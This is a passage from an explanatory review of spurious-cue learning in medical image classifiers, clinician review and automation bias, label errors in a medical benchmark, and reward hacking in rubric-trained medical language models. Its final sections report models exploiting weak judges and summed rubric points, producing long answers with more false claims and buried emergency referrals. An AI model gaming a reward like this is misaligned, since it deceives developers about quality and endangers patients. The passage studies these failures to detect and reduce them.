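Minimising the mutual information between the two heads' answers pushes them towards different features, such as the drain and the lung. Simply rewarding disagreement would not work, because a head that always gave the opposite answer on the unlabelled images would disagree completely and still depend on the same feature. The mutual information would be high in that case, since its answers would be perfectly predictable from the other head's.

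The program then picks the unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most, a person labels a few of them, and the program keeps the head that gets the most right. In experiments where the cue and the label always coincided in the labelled data, DivDis with four new labels outperformed two other methods that used 128 to adjust a trained model. A radiologist could provide four labels in minutes. But the unlabelled set must include images that show the cue without the disease or the disease without the cue, and one of the heads must have learned the right rule. Lee and colleagues also suggest choosing between heads by looking at heat maps of the regions each one uses. This needs no new labels but depends on how well people read such maps.

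### Marking where the disease is

A label such as "pneumothorax" leaves the network to work out which part of the image it refers to. Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*, tested what happens when the training data give the location as well. They scored the models on robustness to known spurious cues:

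| Training labels for collapsed lungs | Robust AUC |
|---|---|
| Present or absent | 0.46 |
| A box around the abnormality | 0.72 |
| An exact outline | 0.82 |

For melanoma, exact outlines gave a robust AUC of 0.73, while ordinary labels again gave one below chance. Boxes and outlines help because they exclude much of the surrounding image, so the pixels that the network learns to label as diseased carry less information about the cue.

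These results also show that difficulty alone can't explain the score of 0.46. A model that learned from outlines did far better on the same robustness test, so the collapsed lungs must have been visible enough to detect. The more robust model in the editing experiment had also learned to outline collapsed lungs, which is consistent with this result. The drawback is that an expert has to draw on each image. When only a few training images had outlines, Saab and colleagues gained five points of robust AUC by using techniques that also learn from images without outlines.

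### Separating the cue from the disease

Feature disentanglement divides a network's internal features into two parts, one for predicting the disease and the other for predicting a known cue. A penalty during training discourages the two parts from sharing information. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several versions of this method with rebalancing, a much simpler remedy that repeats examples with rare combinations of disease and cue until all combinations are equally common.

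One task was to detect fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the cue. Another was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, with an artificial noise pattern as the cue. In both, the cue matched the disease label in 95% of the training images. The "balanced" tests removed this link, and in the "reversed" tests the cue matched the wrong label in 95% of cases. The last column shows how often a simple classifier could identify a patient's sex from the features meant for detecting the disease, where 50% is chance.

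| Method | Fluid, balanced (AUC) | Fluid, reversed (AUC) | Drusen, reversed (AUC) | Sex identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Distance correlation penalty | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation penalty and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information penalty | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |

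Müller and Berens favour combining distance correlation (a measure of how strongly two sets of numbers depend on each other) with rebalancing. The combination did about as well as the mutual information penalty and trained much faster, taking three minutes instead of 52 on the chest X-rays. For fluid, though, rebalancing alone was only 0.01 worse than the combination, which is well within the variation between training runs. A developer who already has labels for the cue could reasonably start with rebalancing alone.

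Rebalancing left a fair amount of information about sex in the disease features and still gave a good AUC, which agrees with the finding from shortcut testing that a model can encode an attribute without relying on it. The benchmark handled one known cue at a time, and Müller and Berens warn that a model may switch to another after developers remove the first. The methods also helped less when the link between cue and disease was weaker than in the main experiment.

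### When the cost of errors goes into the loss

Developers often give diseased images more weight in training because missing pneumonia is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that this weighting can backfire, even though it seems to bring the proxy closer to the intended objective.

They trained the type of network used for CheXNet on chest X-rays in two ways. In one, errors on a chosen disease counted 99 times as much as errors on any other class. In the other, the team trained with equal weights and adjusted the probabilities afterwards. With two classes, the adjustment turns an estimated probability q into

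p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q).

They then judged both models by the weighted loss, which is exactly what the first model had trained to minimise. These are the averages over five runs:

| Disease given extra weight | Weighted loss, weights in training | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 |
| Infiltration (a hazy patch in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 |

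The adjusted model had the lower loss every time. When the team scored the final diagnoses instead of the probabilities, the adjusted model did better for pneumonia and collapsed lungs and equally well for the other two conditions. An equally weighted model without the adjustment did significantly worse than the model with weights in training, so the adjustment was essential.

Autor and colleagues explain this by separating two roles of a loss function. It determines which answer the model should give when it is uncertain, and how much reducing that uncertainty lowers the loss. The weights produce the right answer under uncertainty but can weaken the incentive to reduce it. A patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia should get an adjusted score of 0.92, and one with a 50% chance should get 0.99. Since these scores are nearly the same, learning to tell the two patients apart lowers the loss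 only slightly.

Suppose half of patients have a 10% chance of pneumonia and half have a 50% chance, and the model starts by giving everyone the best single probability. Learning to distinguish the two halves lowers the ordinary loss by 17%, but the weighted loss by only 11%. Increasing all the weights would not help, because developers would need to take smaller training steps. The effect can reverse for patients with very low probabilities, because the weighted loss rewards learning more there. The result therefore may not hold for every disease.

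Rebalancing also changes how much each image counts, but it works because balancing disease and cue together makes the cue useless for predicting the label, so the network has to rely on other features. Weighting by disease alone leaves the cue as informative as before. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards doesn't remove the cue's influence either. With two classes, the formula keeps all patients in the same order, so a model's AUC on collapsed lungs without drains would not change.

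## Clinician review of models, explanations and labels

Editing images, matching patients and rebalancing training data all require someone to suspect a cue first. In the chest drain case, a radiologist suspected the cue after examining the model's mistakes. People call this "clinician review", but they also use the term for a doctor checking a model's answer on a single patient, or a physician correcting the labels a model learns from. Each job gives the clinician different information, so a clinician can do one well and have almost no chance of finding a spurious cue while doing another.

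### Reading a model's mistakes together

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the radiologist's method an error audit. The auditor examines a model's false positives and false negatives, looking for a recognisable kind of case that is more common among these errors than among the model's correct answers.

Reviewing a model's mistakes can only suggest a hypothesis, such as the radiologist's suspicion that the model misses collapsed lungs in patients without drains. If most patients with a collapsed lung had no drain, most of the missed patients would have none either, even if drains made no difference to the model. Labelling the remaining cases for drains shows whether the model misses a larger share of the patients without them.

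The published sensitivities suggest that the pattern was easy to see. If a model missed 1% of 800 collapsed lungs with drains and 15% of 200 without, it would miss 8 drained cases and 30 undrained ones. Undrained cases would then make up 79% of the misses but only 20% of all the collapsed lungs. A radiologist who read 20 of the misses would find about 16 without a drain, compared with about four in a random sample of 20 from all the collapsed lungs.

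An audit like this needs the true diagnosis for each image, to show which answers were mistakes, and it needs those mistakes collected in one place. It also needs a reviewer who understands the images, because a person without medical training can spot a tube in an X-ray but might not realise that the tube is the treatment and that patients without one are in more danger.

An audit takes less labelling than schema completion and can find a subgroup that no one thought to list, but it is less thorough. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon acknowledge that it finds only effects large enough to notice in a sample small enough for a person to read. Suppose a dangerous subclass makes up 1% of cases, and the model misses half of those but only 5% of the others. The subclass then accounts for about 9% of the misses, or roughly two in a sample of 20 misses, which an auditor could easily overlook.

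An auditor cannot see some of the cues that models rely on. In the pneumonia study, the image properties that identified the hospital were spread across most of the picture and meant nothing to a human reader. If a cue accompanies the disease in every test image, a model that relies on it makes no mistakes on those images, so the auditor has no errors to examine.

### Editing skin images until the answer changes

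An auditor can also start from the model's decisions instead of its mistakes. In *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) describes an audit of this kind, done with dermatologists after the study of COVID-19 models. It covered five skin cancer classifiers whose task was to tell melanomas from harmless lesions that resemble them. Two were smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. A third, DeepDerm, reproduced a well-known academic system that its developers had compared to a dermatologist.

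For each classifier, the team trained an image generator to alter a picture until the classifier's prediction changed, while keeping the picture realistic and close to the original. The generator made two versions of every image, one classified as benign and one as malignant. In one example, Scanoma scored the original lesion 0.82, above its malignancy threshold of 0.50, and the altered versions 0.08 and 0.94. The benign version had lighter, more even pigment and fewer brown spots on the surrounding skin.

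An earlier version of this technique could alter features that had no effect on the classifier, which would have misled anyone comparing the two pictures. The team modified the training so that the generator changed a feature only when the change moved the score in the desired direction. Two dermatologists, blinded and working independently, then reviewed pairs from a pool of thousands of images in random order. They recorded which picture looked more like a melanoma and every difference they saw.

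Some results were reassuring. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for all five classifiers, and it nearly always pushed the score towards malignancy, as it would for a dermatologist. The exception was the ModelDerm classifier when the team tested it on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. Its developers had trained it only on ordinary photographs.

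The skin around the lesion also affected the classifiers' output. Nearby brown spots made some classifiers more likely to predict cancer and others less likely. Hair usually lowered the score on dermatoscope images but could raise it on ordinary photographs. A pink tint over the whole picture affected the output of most classifiers.

The team tested the effect of tint directly by shifting the colour of 20,260 images. Pinker images lowered DeepDerm's score, by as much as 0.17 on average, and raised Scanoma's, as expected from the dermatologists' notes. A different lamp or camera setting could therefore change a patient's result. The team tested only this cue because it had no reliable way to alter most of the others in isolation.

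Medical knowledge also helps in judging a cue once someone has found it. Brown spots on nearby skin can indicate sun damage, which raises the risk of melanoma, even though the spots look like a distraction. DeGrave cites a later study that found sun damage more often around melanomas than around benign moles. A dermatologist might reasonably keep that cue and reject the pink tint.

This kind of audit can find a cue without true diagnoses, so it could work even where the cue and the disease always occur together in the test data. But the generator must be able to change one without the other, and the chest X-ray experiments showed that an editing program can erase a drain along with the collapsed lung. DeGrave also notes that the generator may rarely change the size of a lesion and that it reveals little about features that are rare in the images, such as stitches. The dermatologists could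 record only differences they noticed and could describe. They usually agreed on the direction of a feature's effect but not on how often it appeared.

A classifier that agrees with experts is not necessarily accurate. On both image collections, Scanoma's answers matched the dermatologists' impressions best, although other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma. Outside auditors also need access to the model, and the developers of several other prominent systems declined to share theirs.

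### Checking one patient at a time

A doctor usually sees a model's answers one by one. Suppose a doctor treats three patients a year who have a collapsed lung and no drain, and the model finds 75% of such cases. The chance that it finds all three is 0.75³, or 42%. The chance of exactly one miss is also 42%, and the chance of two or more is 16%. In most years the doctor sees at most one miss, which looks like bad luck. The doctor may not learn of a miss at all if the patient goes home after a reassuring result and returns to a different hospital.

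A doctor who doesn't notice what a model's wrong answers have in common could still protect patients by overruling them. Several trials have tested how well clinicians do this. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. They saw a standard model's predictions for some cases and a systematically biased model's predictions for others. A random half of the clinicians also saw an explanation of each prediction, based on the patient's chest X-ray. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed with AI, in percentage points.

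| Predictions shown | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A careful reader could have seen from this that something was wrong, yet the explanations improved accuracy by only 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval is consistent with a modest benefit, but clinicians who saw the explanations still did significantly worse than clinicians with no AI.

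Experience helps somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
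|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The design probably exaggerates the danger in ordinary practice, because few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time. Inaccurate advice from people can mislead doctors too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered doctors' accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

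A trial with a more accurate model found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with AI help, 477 of which corrected errors the same pathologists had made without it. The model was wrong in only 120 readings, and in 12 of those the pathologist switched from a correct diagnosis to the model's incorrect one.

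The help was clearly worth having, but the pathologists were a weak check on the model. They gave the model's wrong answer in 93 of the 120 readings, or 78%. In 81 of those, the pathologist had already been wrong without AI, so deference to the model explains only a few of the matches. People and models often fail on the same difficult cases, and a reviewer who shares the model's mistake has no reason to report it.

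A randomised trial in real consultations, described in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, also suggests that doctors don't simply copy a model's output. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's assessment from the notes of doctors who had not, and it did little better than chance. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the strength of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. The varied results of these trials fit that conclusion.

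### What a heat map can reveal

Many explanations of image models are heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that most affect the output. The simplest kind computes ∂p/∂xᵢ for every pixel, where p is the model's probability and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. A large value means that p is sensitive to small changes in that pixel. Other kinds blur or cover part of the image and record how much p changes.

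Heat maps have helped researchers find cues that sit in one place. DeGrave credits heat maps and subgroup comparisons with exposing the metal side markers in the pneumonia study. But the pink tint in the skin images has no location, and a feature such as uneven pigment lies inside the lesion, which a heat map would highlight for a sensible model too. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues argue in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* that heat maps suit dermatology poorly for this reason. A chest drain raises the same difficulty, since a map that highlights the lung could come from a model that detects the collapse or one that detects the drain.

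DeGrave found that several teams behind early COVID-19 models had published one to three heat maps each. That is enough to confirm a suspicion or reassure a reader, but far too few to reveal an unexpected pattern across a dataset.

Heat maps also seem to add little to a doctor's accuracy on single cases. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, though accuracy was already near 88% without it, which left limited room for improvement.

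### Correcting the labels a model learns from

Clinicians can also review the answers that a model trains on. This matters most when those answers serve as a reward, because training then pushes the model towards any mistakes in them.

In *Scalably Enhancing the Clinical Validity of a Task Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited MedCalc-Bench, a public collection of about 11,000 patient notes, each paired with a question that asks for one of 55 medical scores. One of these, the LACE score, estimates the risk that a patient will return to hospital. In the paper's example, a four-day stay adds 4 points, an emergency admission adds 3, other illnesses add 2 and recent emergency visits add 2, for a total of 11. The benchmark's developers had used GPT-4 to extract such facts from the notes, and then used short programs to calculate the scores. If GPT-4 overlooked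 the recent emergency visits, the answer recorded as correct would be 9, and a model that answered 11 would be marked wrong.

Ye and colleagues first asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more recent model with access to web search, to check each of the 1,047 test labels five times. It judged 279 of them (26.6%) to be wrong in at least four of the five checks. The mistakes fell into several types:

- GPT-4 had extracted the wrong fact. In one case it appears to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, a different blood protein.
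- The program had the wrong formula. One counted part of a coma score twice.
- The question had no sensible answer. One asked for a correction that applies to high blood sugar, although the patient's was low. Another asked how much fluid to give a patient who turned out to be a cat weighing 1.1 kg.

The team then had Gemini calculate the scores from scratch without access to the original labels. Gemini gave a consistent answer for 887 test questions. In 220 of these, the new value differed from the original label by more than 5%, and in another 66 it classified the score as impossible to calculate. Together, these make up 32.2% of the 887.

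To find out which labels were better, three physicians calculated 50 of the scores themselves without seeing either version. The new labels agreed with the physicians 37 times and the original labels 10 times. Ye and colleagues had picked these questions from among the largest disagreements, so the 20% agreement rate for the original labels does not apply to the whole dataset. The new labels were still wrong, by the physicians' standard, on 13 of the 50. Only one physician answered each question, and some questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, for a patient taking 70 mg of methadone a day, older US guidance gives an equivalent morphine dose of 840 mg, while the current guidance gives 329 mg.

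### How wrong labels change a trained model

Ye and colleagues also measured what the labels do in training. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, by reinforcement learning on the same 4,593 questions in the same order. One copy earned its reward by matching the original labels and the other by matching the new ones. For each question the model wrote eight answers. Each answer received a reward R of 0.1 for a readable format and another 0.9 for matching the label. The algorithm then compared it with the average of the eight:

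A = R − R̄

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose six of the eight answers are medically correct and two repeat a mistake in the label. The two wrong answers each get a reward of 1.0 and the six correct answers each get 0.1, so the average is 0.325. The wrong answers therefore have A = +0.675 and the correct answers have A = −0.225. The model learns to make the mistake, even though it usually got the question right.

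On the 887 test questions, the model trained on the new labels scored 71.4% and the one trained on the original labels scored 62.6%, a gap of 8.7 points before rounding. The new labels gave better results in all nine combinations of training settings the team tried. This is direct evidence that errors in a reward can carry over into a model's behaviour instead of averaging out, although the drop in score was much smaller than the share of labels in dispute.

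The result is weaker evidence that the second model was better at medicine. The team graded both models against the new labels, which favours the model trained on labels from the same process. Under those labels, the right response to 7.4% of the test questions was to decline to answer, which the original labels never rewarded. Learning when to decline could therefore account for much of the gap, and that skill, though useful, is different from calculating scores correctly. Grading both models against a random set of physicians' answers would show how much of the improvement is real.

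Using one AI model to choose what physicians review can also leave errors undetected. If Gemini and GPT-4 misread a note in the same way, their labels agree and no physician reviews the question. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Reviewing a random sample of the agreed labels would show how common such shared mistakes are.

### Better tools, second readers and pooled records

One response to automation bias is to design software that withholds predictions that might mislead. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians deciding how to treat respiratory failure. When the software withheld a prediction, it notified the clinician that it was deferring to them. The table covers only the conditions for which the model's predictions were wrong or likely to mislead.

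| What the clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Patients left without needed treatment | Patients given unneeded treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The wrong predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the increase in unneeded treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. Some clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Missed treatment rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and 2 points among those who had. Practice may therefore help, but the experienced group also differed in age and profession.

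The test favoured the software because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real product would have to identify its likely errors without the true diagnoses. That would be hard for a model that relies on a spurious cue, since its confidence may be just as high when the cue leads to a wrong prediction.

Better explanations are another possibility. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models* describes a method, similar to DeGrave's, that alters one feature of an image at a time and shows the results to a panel with varied expertise. Its developers applied it to eight tasks involving eyes and chest X-rays. These tools help a group of experts study a model at leisure, which is different from helping a doctor decide about one patient. The systematic review of explanation methods describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical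 expertise preferred altered images to heat maps and trusted them more, which would be harmful if the model were wrong.

A second reader can catch mistakes that the first one made by chance. Two readers who each miss 20% of cases would together miss only 4% if their mistakes were unrelated. But readers tend to struggle with the same images, and seeing the model's answer first can mislead both.

Second readers may also disagree about the right answer. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked a radiologist and two trainee radiologists to grade 50 knee X-rays for arthritis. Their agreement on the exact grade was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After discussion, they gave 23 of the 50 the grade for doubtful signs of arthritis.

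The choice of labels and images affected how useful an AI assistant appeared to be. Fifty-one high school students had graded the same X-rays with and without help from a model trained on labels from the same public collection. Their accuracy against the public labels rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the model's help. Their accuracy against the panel's labels, on the 27 images the panel considered clear, rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance. Much of the apparent benefit came from the 23 doubtful images, on which the model had steered the students towards the public label. Baltay and colleagues do not claim that their panel was right and the public labels wrong. The students were not clinicians, but the same problem can arise with doctors, whose decisions also have to be scored against some set of labels.

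Pooling records addresses the weakness of single-case review more directly. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon propose that hospitals have experts audit a model's errors after it goes into use and report any new subgroup to a shared schema, which would guide testing elsewhere. Twenty doctors who each see three untreated collapsed lungs a year see 60 between them. If the model detects 75% of these, it misses about 15, compared with three if it detects 95%. An auditor with all 60 records would almost certainly notice the difference.

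Their proposal includes no results from hospitals that have tried it, and its success would depend on what hospitals record. Each entry would need the model's answer, the true diagnosis and the image, so that an auditor could look for features nobody had listed. Missed cases are the hardest to collect, because a patient cleared by both the model and the doctor may never get another scan. A hospital could have radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays that the model cleared, but this would take a lot of their time. If one in 200 of those X-rays showed a missed collapsed lung, they would have to read about 3,000 to find 15.

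## The same failures in medical language models trained on rubric rewards

Developers train some medical language models to maximize a reward, so these models allow a closer comparison with reward hacking than image classifiers do. Researchers can save copies of such a model during training and check whether its answers also improve by other measures as the reward rises.

### How a checklist becomes a reward

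Reinforcement learning is easiest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. A message such as "My baby has a fever" has no single correct reply, and a mostly sound reply can contain one dangerous sentence. Developers therefore use a rubric, a checklist of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. Physicians can write well-grounded rubrics, but Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConRub-Med* that this is expensive, so language models write many of them.

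Each criterion i has a weight wᵢ. A second language model, the judge, reads the answer and returns sᵢ = 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The rubric reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives an example from real training data. A user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks what could be causing it. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233, including these four:

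| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that the pain followed a car accident | 8 |
| Avoids giving one certain diagnosis | 9 |
| Lists urgent warning signs | 10 |
| Describes whiplash or neck strain as common after collisions | 7 |

An answer that met only these four criteria would earn 34 of 233 points, a score of 0.15. The first criterion gives 8 points for repeating something the user just said.

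Training then makes the model's higher-scoring answers to each question more likely, as in the experiment on corrected medical scores.

### Judges that give credit by mistake

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, a panel of three more capable models applied the same rubrics to the model's latest answers. The panel's verdicts were not used in training.

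The team took the criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the one before, and measured the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise under the weak judge.

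This share can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. Suppose the model earns 100 new credits early in training, 39 of them undeserved. If it later earns only 60, because it has few real improvements left to make, the same 39 mistakes come to 65%. Scores on HealthBench, an independent test with rubrics written by physicians, are better evidence that the answers got worse:

| Training step | HealthBench score, weak judge | HealthBench score, strong judge |
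|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain, while the reward kept rising. The model still finished well above its starting score, so a developer who compared only the first and last versions would have seen an improvement.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the judge had given full credit for meeting part of a requirement. In 35%, it had credited something the answer implied but did not state, and in 29% it had accepted a related point in place of the exact one. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three causes occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

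*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested judges by deleting the evidence, much as other researchers blacked out the lungs in X-rays. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model notes only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still credits it with meeting the requirement.

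Fan and Yoon took 1,000 credited answers and had GPT-5.5 remove everything that met the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time. When GPT-5.5 removed generic statements instead, the judges gave credit 93.1% and 95.0% of the time, respectively. The required content therefore influenced the verdict, but much less than it should have. GPT-5.5 may have left some of that content in, which would make the judges look worse than they are.

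A developer who can't afford a panel has another option. Mahmoud and colleagues let the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then calculated how probable the same model found those answers with and without the rubric:

Δ = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

Δ is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model's ordinary answers become more like those it writes when shown the rubric. Under the weak judge, Δ peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the reward didn't indicate that training should stop. But Δ measures progress towards meeting the rubric's criteria, so it can't reveal anything the rubric omits.

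The panel is an imperfect reference too. The team compared several models with human experts on about 3,200 medical verdicts. On an agreement scale where 100 is perfect, the panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9, the strong training judge 80.2 and the weak one 76.3. The strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the 15–21% may be the panel's mistakes.

### What the rubric leaves out

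A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's answers with those of the model trained under the strong judge. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When it judged without them, it preferred the original on 78.4%. These are the average ratings it gave without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7:

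| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The team attributes this pattern to the kinds of criteria in the rubrics. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, held 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the absence of something, such as a false statement, held 8.6%. During training, the model's success rate on presence criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, which added 0.902 × 14.9 = 13.4 points to its overall score. Its success rate on absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%, which lowered the score by 0.2 points. Even if it had failed every absence criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points.

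Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should include, but they can't list every way it might mislead. Over training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and came to contain more false claims. Answers that met more presence criteria made more claims, but the share of false claims was no higher. The extra errors therefore seem to come mainly from making more claims. These are correlations, and the team does not claim to have shown the cause.

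However, the judges without rubrics were not neutral, because their instructions asked them to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a short accurate answer above a long one with several mistakes. Such instructions can greatly affect the result. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the same instructions to compare one of its own trained models with the original, and the trained model won 44% of the time. Under another team's instructions, it won 85% of the time. The drop in factual correctness depends less on the judges' preferences, because a patient who reads a longer answer does encounter more false claims.

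### How easy points offset a missed referral

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal using criteria written by physicians. The team trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, with the usual weighted sum and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and the team kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

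| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, tighter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model answered the message about the feverish baby in 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is not to bury the referral in a long answer. In another case, it wrote 2,165 characters before advising a call to 911.

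Summing rubric points ignores how hard each criterion is to meet. In the car accident rubric, an answer loses 10 points for leaving out the urgent warning signs but earns 15 for repeating that there was an accident and mentioning whiplash. A small model may lack the clinical reasoning to recognise an emergency, but it can add familiar facts to almost any answer, so training favours adding them.

The team checked these incentives before training anything. They edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical questions and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100:

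| Edit | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Rephrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, deleting the most important advice changed the reward no more than rephrasing did. This test takes little effort, and a developer could run it on any rubric to find bad incentives.

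ProRubric is the team's alternative. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and an answer earns a group's weight only if it meets all the group's criteria. If qᵢ is 1 when the answer satisfies criterion i and Wₖ is the total weight of group k, the reward is

R = Σₖ (Wₖ × the product of the qᵢ in group k) / Σₖ Wₖ.

A single failure makes the product zero. Each group also loses its points if the answer triggers its failure clause, for example by treating an emergency as non-urgent. For the car accident, recognising the emergency is worth 59 points, explaining possible causes 118, describing the likely tests 36 and communicating clearly 20. An answer can no longer make up for missing warning signs with other points from the same group.

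An answer can still make up for failing one group with points from the others. If it fails the emergency group and passes the rest, it earns 174/233, or 0.75. This helps explain why appropriateness recovered only to 36.8, far below the original model's 54.1. Deleting key advice also doesn't lower the score if the answer was already failing that group, which may be why the penalty in the edit test was only 2.2 points.

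Length alone does not account for the damage, since answers about 40% shorter were hardly more appropriate, although they were still more than twice as long as the original model's. The questions and rubrics did not cause it either. When the team instead trained the model to imitate example answers from the same collection, appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage was about as high as with ProRubric. The collection's makers had chosen each example as the best of six by rubric score. A rubric can therefore help to select good answers even when training directly on its score makes answers less appropriate, though the quality of the examples may explain much of the improvement. However, imitation lowered the model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 65.2 to 59.5.

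### Whether to add criteria or change the sum

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the failures to missing rubric criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes them more to summing the criterion scores. Its results support both explanations. Grouping the existing criteria without changing their wording raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9. Keeping the sum but adding one criterion, for answering the question, staying in scope and suiting the user, raised it to 34.2. ProRubric with the extra criterion reached 43.1. Part of the gain from the extra criterion is unsurprising, because it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria.

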